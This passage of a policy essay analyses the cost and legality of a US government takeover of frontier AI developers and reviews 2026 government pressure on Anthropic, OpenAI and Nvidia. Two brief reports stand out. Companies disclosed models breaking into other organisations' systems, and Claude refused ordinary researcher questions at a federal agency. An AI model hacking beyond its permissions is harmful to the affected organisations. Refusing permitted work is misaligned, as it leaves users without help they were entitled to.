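Most of that compute belongs to other companies. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, lists three other arrangements. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity under a deal that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. It leases Google chips from a separate company that bought them with about $35 billion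 of debt. It also has a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf, which will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028.

A government that took every share in Anthropic would therefore still be renting computing capacity, and SpaceX could end its contract. The government could keep the capacity through priority orders under the DPA, or take the data centres as well and pay their owners. Either way, it would have to deal with companies that have several interests in the outcome. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) explains.

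A government that took over a whole AI company would also take on its financial commitments. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If the government took only the weights and the code, these commitments would stay with a company that had little left to sell, and its suppliers might get nothing from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court denied compensation to a firm whose contract to buy steel became worthless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output.

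OpenAI also rents most of its compute, so taking it over would raise similar problems. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, owns many of the data centres that hold them, and sells the models through its own products. A government that took Alphabet would get nearly everything in the table, along with a search engine, YouTube and the Android operating system. If it took only DeepMind, it would have to separate one division's staff, files and machines from a company worth trillions of dollars, and would probably end up renting compute from Alphabet. DeepMind has no traded shares of its own, so a court setting compensation would have no market price to start from.

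### Why researchers can leave

The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts won't order people to do a job even if they signed a contract to do it. California, where most frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Congress could conceivably conscript researchers, as it drafted doctors during the Korean War, but it couldn't force them to have good ideas. The draft also has not covered foreigners on temporary visas, who include many AI researchers.

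jhallard describes how a developer might decline under government pressure. People stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and then three or four important researchers leave within a month. The scenario is invented, and its author is one former employee, but the description of the incentives is plausible. Many core researchers were already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before Anthropic listed its shares. A takeover would turn their shares into cash, and it would remove one of their main reasons to stay unless the government replaced the shares they had yet to earn.

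The United States already has a way to employ scientists on secret work without making them civil servants. At Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. The contractor changed in 2006 and again in 2018, and most of the staff stayed on under the new employer. In a takeover of an AI company, the state could likewise own the model weights while researchers kept their managers and colleagues.

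The pay would be harder to match. Contractors can pay more than the civil service, but federal rules normally limit what they can charge the government for one employee to well under $1 million a year, with exceptions for scarce specialists. AI companies give their staff much of their pay in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. At that rate, replacing the shares with cash would cost about $10 billion a year. That is small compared with the price of the company, but Congress would have to accept many researchers earning more than the president's $400,000 salary.

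Weapons physicists at the national laboratories have few other places to do their work, whereas AI researchers can move to a competitor. The laboratories' record is therefore more encouraging for a government that takes over every American frontier developer than for one that takes over a single company. Even then, researchers could go abroad, and the clearances needed at weapons laboratories normally go only to citizens.

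Staff may lose some of this bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90 per cent of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. jhallard suggests that a developer run by 15 executives with largely automated research would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. But deciding what to try is a different task from writing code, and people at OpenAI still do most of it.

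### What the shares are worth

Anthropic has had a market price since 19 November 2026, when it became the first standalone frontier developer to list on a stock exchange. In early October, prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion. By early November they were discussing $1.2 to 1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company then sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

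Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17. At that price, the shares already issued were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers, and the company was worth $1.8 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which adds shares that staff and others have a right to receive. By 3 December the shares had risen to close at $121.04, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*. At that price, the issued shares are worth about $1.6 trillion and the fully diluted company about $2.2 trillion.

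The bill for the whole company would probably fall between these figures. The government would owe something to holders of options or notes that convert into shares, but it could argue that it owed nothing for shares staff had not yet earned. It would also acquire Anthropic's cash. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and raised more than $100 billion in November, so the government might recover $200 billion or more of what it paid.

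OpenAI has no public share price. It sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September. In November it raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. On 1 December, Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI was still trying to raise up to $20 billion at the same valuation. The $1.25 trillion figure therefore comes from negotiations over less than 2 per cent of the company, and a court might value the whole company differently.

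The table uses these values and a figure of roughly $1 trillion for annual US defence spending. For a one-year seizure, it assumes the government pays the owners 10 per cent of the company's value. Running costs are four times third-quarter costs, including share-based pay.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both | Both, measured in US defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent of the shares | $1.62–2.24 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $2.87–3.49 trillion | About 3 to 3½ years |
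| 51 per cent of the shares | $0.83–1.14 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.47–1.78 trillion | About 1½ to 2 years |
| One-year seizure | $162–224 billion | $125 billion | $287–349 billion | About 3 to 4 months |
| Annual running costs, before revenue | $70 billion | $94 billion | $164 billion | About 2 months |

The comparison with defence overstates the cost of a purchase in one respect. The armed forces use up most of their budget each year, while a government that bought Anthropic could sell it again if the company was still worth something. But the government would have to find the money first, and the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for the DPA in 2027 would buy less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's issued shares.

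Most of that price has little to do with security. It reflects the profits that investors expect the company to earn from customers over many years. An official worried about cyberattacks wants the model, the people who can improve it and the machines to run it, and buying the whole company is an expensive way to get them.

### Why 51 per cent would not buy control

At most companies, a majority of the shares would let the government choose the board, but at Anthropic it could spend $1 trillion on ordinary shares and still lose every contested vote. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust holds special stock that lets it elect most of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Neither class of stock has any claim to Anthropic's profits.

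Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the government might take only the special stock, which would give it control of the company while leaving ordinary shareholders nearly all its economic value. He thinks a court would award some compensation, since control of Anthropic is clearly worth something, but perhaps far less than the value of the whole company.

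One long-standing rule favours a low price, because compensation depends on what the owner loses, not on what the government gains. If a court valued control at 5 per cent of the company, the government would owe roughly $80 to 110 billion, but nobody knows whether a court would choose that figure. Control should be worth much more than the slight premium that Alphabet's ordinary voting shares carry over its non-voting shares, because outside investors who buy those votes still can't outvote the founders.

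Ordinary shareholders would sue if the value of their shares fell. Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic's legal form lets its directors put the company's public purpose ahead of profit, and the prospectus warns that the trust may act against shareholders' interests. But investors who accepted that risk agreed to trust the founders and trustees, and could reasonably say they never agreed to government control.

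The special stock might also be less useful than it looks. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but control passes to the trust once enough founders have left. If the government took the founders' share and enough founders left as a result, the share might lose its power.

The government could take control of OpenAI in a similar way. A nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the company's shares but appoints the entire board, so the government would need the nonprofit's right to appoint directors more than 51 per cent of the stock.

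### The cost of a temporary seizure

The 10 per cent used for a one-year seizure is only a rough estimate of the return shareholders might expect. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's junior debt seems to yield about 8.5 per cent, and shareholders take more risk than lenders.

Other methods give very different figures. Under the formula used for railways in the First World War, which was based on operating income over three earlier years, Anthropic would receive nothing, because it made its first quarterly operating profit only in the spring of 2026. If the government instead used the company's adjusted operating profit (which leaves out some costs) for the third quarter, compensation for a year would be about $7 billion.

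At the other extreme, a year under government control could severely damage the business. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, but many of its customers pay only for what they use, so they could quickly move to a competitor. If the government returned the company at half its former value, the owners could cite *Kimball Laundry* and claim losses of $800 billion or more. The seizure might then cost about as much as buying a majority of the shares.

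The government's annual costs would depend just as heavily on customers. At third-quarter rates, running the two companies costs about $164 billion a year, and their revenue covers all but about $56 billion of that. Nearly all of the shortfall is OpenAI's. If the government withdrew the best models from sale, taxpayers would have to pay closer to the full $164 billion. Costs are also likely to grow. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything.

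### The date of the valuation

The cost of taking over a company can depend heavily on the day chosen to value it. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports. The value of its issued shares rose from about $1 trillion to $1.63 trillion in those eight days, though the company had changed little. A government that took it at the November low would have paid over $600 billion less than one that took it on 3 December.

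Even if the valuation date were fixed, the company's value would be open to dispute. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares in the offering, roughly 7 per cent of those in issue, so trading in a small part of the company sets the price for all of it. Analysts' price targets run from $90 to $181.90, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*. Those targets value the issued shares at about $1.2 trillion to $2.4 trillion, and each side in a lawsuit could find an expert to defend the end of that range it preferred.

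The government can also act to lower the price it would pay. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might lose revenue because of two government actions in 2026: the president's February order that federal agencies stop using its models, and the June export restrictions. Government contracts provide less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so the June restrictions probably threaten its value more. jhallard describes a harsher strategy, in which the government uses investigations and threats of nationalisation to frighten investors until the company needs a rescue, then demands seats on the board.

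If government restrictions reduced Anthropic's value by 30 per cent and the government took the company six months later, it would pay nearly $500 billion less for the issued shares, unless the owners persuaded a court to restore the earlier price. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that compensation should not fall because of the government's own plan to take the property. The owners would therefore try to prove that the restrictions were part of the takeover. The government would reply that it had imposed them for a separate security reason, and that any buyer would have paid less for a company under those restrictions. The court might rely on internal documents to decide which account to believe.

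A company's market price would tend to rise as the case for taking it over grew stronger. If its models reached expert level and investors knew it, the shares would probably cost much more than they do today. The government could pay less only by acting before investors understood how good the models were, perhaps after seeing secret test results. A company in financial trouble would be much cheaper, but officials would probably have less reason to want it.

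### Shareholders, staff and machines abroad

Foreign ownership wouldn't stop the United States from taking the shares. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware law treats their shares as located in the state wherever the owners live. But taking foreign owners' shares could cause diplomatic problems. Japan's SoftBank has put about $65 billion into OpenAI, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought Anthropic shares in the November private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A 1953 treaty requires the United States to compensate Japanese owners promptly, and the Japanese government could take up SoftBank's case. Any state AI project would need TSMC's chips, so the US government would have strong reasons to pay TSMC without a dispute.

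An American order has much less force over people and property abroad, where courts generally refuse to enforce another government's seizure of local property. The US government would do better to take the shares of the American parent and then act as the owner of its foreign subsidiaries. Spain did something similar when it expropriated the Rumasa group in 1983. In *Williams & Humbert* (1986), Britain's highest court allowed a sherry company from the group to bring claims in England under its new management.

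Foreign governments could still resist. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or reverse a change of control over an AI business on security grounds. DeepMind's British staff could resign and join a local competitor, where American clearance rules would not apply. Anthropic also rents chips from Nscale, a British cloud company that the US government could not direct as easily as an American one.

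If a developer serves customers from overseas data centres, it may keep copies of its model weights there. After nationalising the company, the US government could order the local staff to delete them, but the host government might tell the staff to keep them. The host government would then have the model without having paid for the company.

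## How far US control went in 2026 without a change of ownership

Buying the leading developers would cost trillions of dollars, but a government can try to influence their decisions for very little. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to influence four decisions: what the military may do with a model, who may use a new one, how developers check their own safety, and who runs Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips. All the companies remained in private ownership.

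### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. It identified no supply-chain risk in Anthropic's products before March 2026. Neither side disputes these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

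Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude or technically block forbidden uses.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its conditions but kept two. Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, over the winter and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

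On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department, or he might instead use the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat was at first known only from the press, but the government has since not disputed Anthropic's account of the meeting in court.

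The threatened DPA order would have given the Pentagon the model it wanted, provided the courts agreed that the act can override a supplier's terms. A designation, the other threat, removes the model from the Pentagon's systems and penalises the company. When Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, the government chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether the DPA can force a developer to drop its restrictions.

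On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the same risk from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which ruled in opposite ways.

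In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic in March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Officials first argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude after the military had installed it, but they backed away from this because Anthropic cannot access those copies. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it the chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires.

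Lin also saw the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security days before officials called the company a danger. This argument is weaker than her others, because the military can depend on a product and also worry that its maker will withhold it in a crisis. But that worry doesn't explain the ban on unrelated business, since a contractor using Claude for payroll doesn't endanger military operations.

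Lin's March injunction (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her saying that if officials were concerned about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the ruling "a disgrace".

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

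The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It held that he did not have to show hostile intent, because the 2018 act refers to "any person". He had skipped procedures that the act requires, but the majority thought this had made no difference. It also found that he had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 act requires malicious intent, as section 3252 does.

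Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The refusals seem to have happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic's assertion is more serious, because a commander would have reason to worry about a supplier that judges individual operations. It is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's public statement that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

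The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology is a danger even if the supplier means no harm. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't justify the wider ban that Lin struck down.

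National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, under the majority's reasoning, the government might now use the 2018 act against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with military needs. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

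Two days later, the full court had not ruled on the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, a permanent injunction blocks the wider ban, while the designation under the 2018 act remains in force. The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts and order contractors to remove it from their work on those contracts. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, which are much broader limits than the two in the court record. He also said the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities,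 but it had used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

After the dispute, the Pentagon could still choose its suppliers and Anthropic could still set its own terms. The Pentagon never got Claude without the two restrictions, but it showed other companies what refusing might cost. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It could afford to refuse because little of its revenue comes from the government. Refusing would have been much harder for a company that sold mainly to the military.

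### Who may use a new model

The administration gained far more control over releases. After Anthropic announced in April how well Mythos could find software flaws, officials began looking for a way to examine such models before public release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a framework through which developers may ask whether the framework covers an unreleased model.

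The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or advance approval of models. But NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section creates what a compulsory system would need most, a government test for detecting when a model has become dangerous.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government did use compulsion, but under a different law. The Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the company's flagship for cybersecurity. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable to the public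 for about 18 days.

The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which would have left Anthropic little chance of a quick remedy in court. The executive order could not have been the basis, since it rules out compulsory approval.

The government's directive restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't quickly tell them from American users, so it withdrew the models from Americans too. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider controls that establish their users' nationality. If they adopt such controls, a similar directive in future would not affect American users' access, and the government would need some other power to stop a domestic release.

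OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without any such order. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that the company said it did not think government control of access should become the long-term default. Also on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small set of organisations that the government had approved. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

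Anthropic and OpenAI had each run a programme that gave selected organisations early access to their strongest cyber models. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC reported in mid-July, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government now had to approve which organisations took part. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. This could be consistent with the report, since a company might join such a programme voluntarily and then have to let officials choose its customers. But if the White House means that it approves nothing, its reply is hard to reconcile with the government's treatment of Mythos 5 in June.

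In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework the executive order had called for, but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, because it sets the standards they must meet and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. In October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even the list of models it covers was unknown.

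Conner's evidence comes mainly from two companies over a few weeks, and only one of them, Anthropic, faced a legal order. He argues that OpenAI complied because the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every developer. That is plausible, given that OpenAI limited its launch two weeks after the directive led Anthropic to disable two models. But a company may also cooperate out of self-interest, which Just Security notes is often why companies accept voluntary rules. A developer that has followed official advice is less likely to take all the blame if someone misuses its model.

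Critics on the left and the right nevertheless describe the system in much the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, calls it a de facto involuntary system of preapproval. The foundation was not neutral, since it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. But it and the Center for American Progress disagree about much else, so their agreement here is some evidence that the description is fair.

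Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy. He imagines a president who gives his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party, or who demands changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. He has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse while the rules remain secret. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a congressional override.

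In June and July, the government decided when the public could use GPT-5.6 and which organisations could have Mythos 5. Since August, outsiders have had no reliable way to tell which releases needed the government's agreement.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration took a much lighter approach to safety inside the companies. Several companies had disclosed over the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and calls for regulation were growing. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for all AI.

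The Accord is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four commitments:

- controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities during training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the team's and the auditor's reports

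The government used no legal power to obtain these promises and gained none from them. The auditors report to the company's own board, and Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. The Accord resembles the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023, though the models are now far more capable.

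The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust liability. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A voluntary agreement under the DPA would have given them some protection, but the Accord does not appear to be one.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by early February 2027). Its announced tasks do not include approving models or giving orders to companies. However, its leaders already have considerable power, so AI companies have good reason to take even its non-binding requests seriously. The leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and can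 investigate the companies; and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting to an affair. American officials suspect the woman of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. A few days later the board said it did not plan to bring him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

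Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, spoken to board members and sent Vice President JD Vance to persuade them. He and Vance reportedly saw Nvidia as important to the economy and Huang as uniquely able to calm the financial markets. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. That day he would not say whether he had called into the board's meeting, but Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* reports that he has since confirmed he did.

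Accounts differ on whether officials also considered a legal threat. On 25 November *The Washington Post* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage over the board. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* summarises the report. One of the three, an administration official, said the government could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have cut its profits. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations "never happened". It is unclear whether the idea reached Trump, Vance or Nvidia. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board did not see the discussions as a threat.

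The DPA does not let a president choose a company's chief executive. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the act at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, said it does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts for this purpose, and that export controls would have pressed the company more effectively. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips to some countries, so the government would not need to threaten it explicitly.

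The government may have achieved more with a promise than with a threat. The *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board suggested that Trump had assured Nvidia that his administration would not punish it for possible export-control or securities violations if it rehired Huang, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*. If so, the government offered not to enforce the law in return for a say over who runs the company. Sharma's *'Never happened'* reports that Nvidia has publicly acknowledged only that it received input from senior levels of the government and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk.

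The board also had commercial reasons to change its mind. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 per cent on the day Huang returned, and employees cheered him at headquarters. But the directors presumably already knew how much investors and staff valued him when they turned him down a few days earlier. So Trump's intervention probably mattered, though he has good reason to exaggerate its effect.

The decision legally remained the board's, and it may still have consequences. Three House committees planned to interview Huang, and he is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in December. Elizabeth Warren, who will soon chair that committee, called his reinstatement "reckless".

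### Whether this was soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation requires state control over a company's important decisions. The company must be unable to carry them out without the government's agreement, and the government's power must last beyond a single case. A government that can only persuade a company, or stop buying from it, does not have this control.

| Decision | Who had the final say | Did the government control it? |
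|---|---|---|
| Permitted military uses of Claude | Anthropic over its terms, the Pentagon over its purchases | No |
| Release of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | The government, by export control for the first and by request for the second | Yes in June and July; unclear since August |
| Safety checks inside developers | The companies | No |
| Nvidia's chief executive | The board, under heavy pressure from the president | Not formally, though it got the result it wanted |

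By mid-2026, The Cairo Review already considered soft nationalisation to be under way, and there are good reasons to agree. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw a leading model from the public, though the government had neither bought shares in the company nor asked Congress to act. Another developer then delayed a model at the government's request. Companies may also give way because they fear an order, so counting only formal orders would understate the government's influence.

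The way officials intervened also supports it. General rules leave companies free to make their own decisions within them, but Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which make it hard for a company to know what it may do without asking. Peter Harrell, a lawyer and visiting scholar at Georgetown University, similarly concluded from the Nvidia reports that the administration is less interested in writing regulations than in commanding specific companies, according to Head Topics' *Pentagon Denies Plan to Use Korean War Law*. A company's owners and the directors they elect normally choose its chief executive, so in this respect the Nvidia episode came closest to ownership.

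But the government's influence was patchy. Anthropic defied the defence secretary and the president in February and kept both restrictions. It won one of its two cases, and in November it listed its shares at one of the highest valuations in the world. A state that controlled the company would hardly have allowed that. There is also no public sign that officials told developers what to research, when to train a new model or what to charge for it. In September the companies' own safety failures gave Trump an excuse to demand more control, but he accepted a page of promises instead.

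Informal control also tends to be fragile. An administration can press a company hard over one issue for a weekend, as happened with Nvidia, but it can't do so over every decision at every developer. Its influence depends on the president's attention and on companies' belief that he will carry out his threats. A later president might give up that influence, and a court or Congress might limit it.

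On balance, the United States soft-nationalised one decision, the release of the most capable cyber models, for several weeks in the summer of 2026. It may have continued to do so under the secret framework. Developers kept control of nearly everything else, so it would be an exaggeration to call the whole American AI industry soft-nationalised.

The events of 2026 also weaken the security case for ownership. The government could block public access to a dangerous model within a day under an existing law, and owning the developer would not have let it do more. It failed to get Claude on the military's terms, but it never tried the compulsory order that Hegseth had threatened. Until a government tries such an order and fails, Anthropic's refusal is poor evidence that it needs to own a developer.

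## State ownership if AI stays an important but ordinary technology

American politicians and executives made several proposals in 2026 for the state to own part of the AI industry. Most were about who should receive the profits and who should step in if there are none, and had little to do with security. These questions would still arise if AI stayed an ordinary technology, because they don't depend on models rivalling the best scientists.

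### Why a powerful technology can spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the fullest account of this scenario in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

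They separate three processes. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a product, and people and organisations change how they work to use it. In a presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example from programming. The language model was the invention and the AI code editor was the product. Adoption began when individuals used AI to make simple apps, and it may lead to software tailored to each user.

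A better model speeds up invention but does much less to speed up adoption, because organisations still have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is liable for mistakes. They move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, often with good reason. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. One hospital system checked the tool and found that it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

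Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose trying to limit who may build powerful AI. The necessary knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the limits would need ever more intrusive enforcement. They would also make everyone dependent on a few developers and vulnerable to their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society harder to damage no matter who has the models. A government can fix vulnerable software, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI early. A centralised project would make society less resilient because it would put all frontier development in one place.

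### Their critics, and the evidence of 2026

The essayist oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and still change human life more than any earlier invention did. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but that this is the wrong test of whether AI is normal. She also thinks some of their policies may be correct even if AI is abnormal, because it would then be even more important to strengthen defences before adversaries strengthen their attacks.

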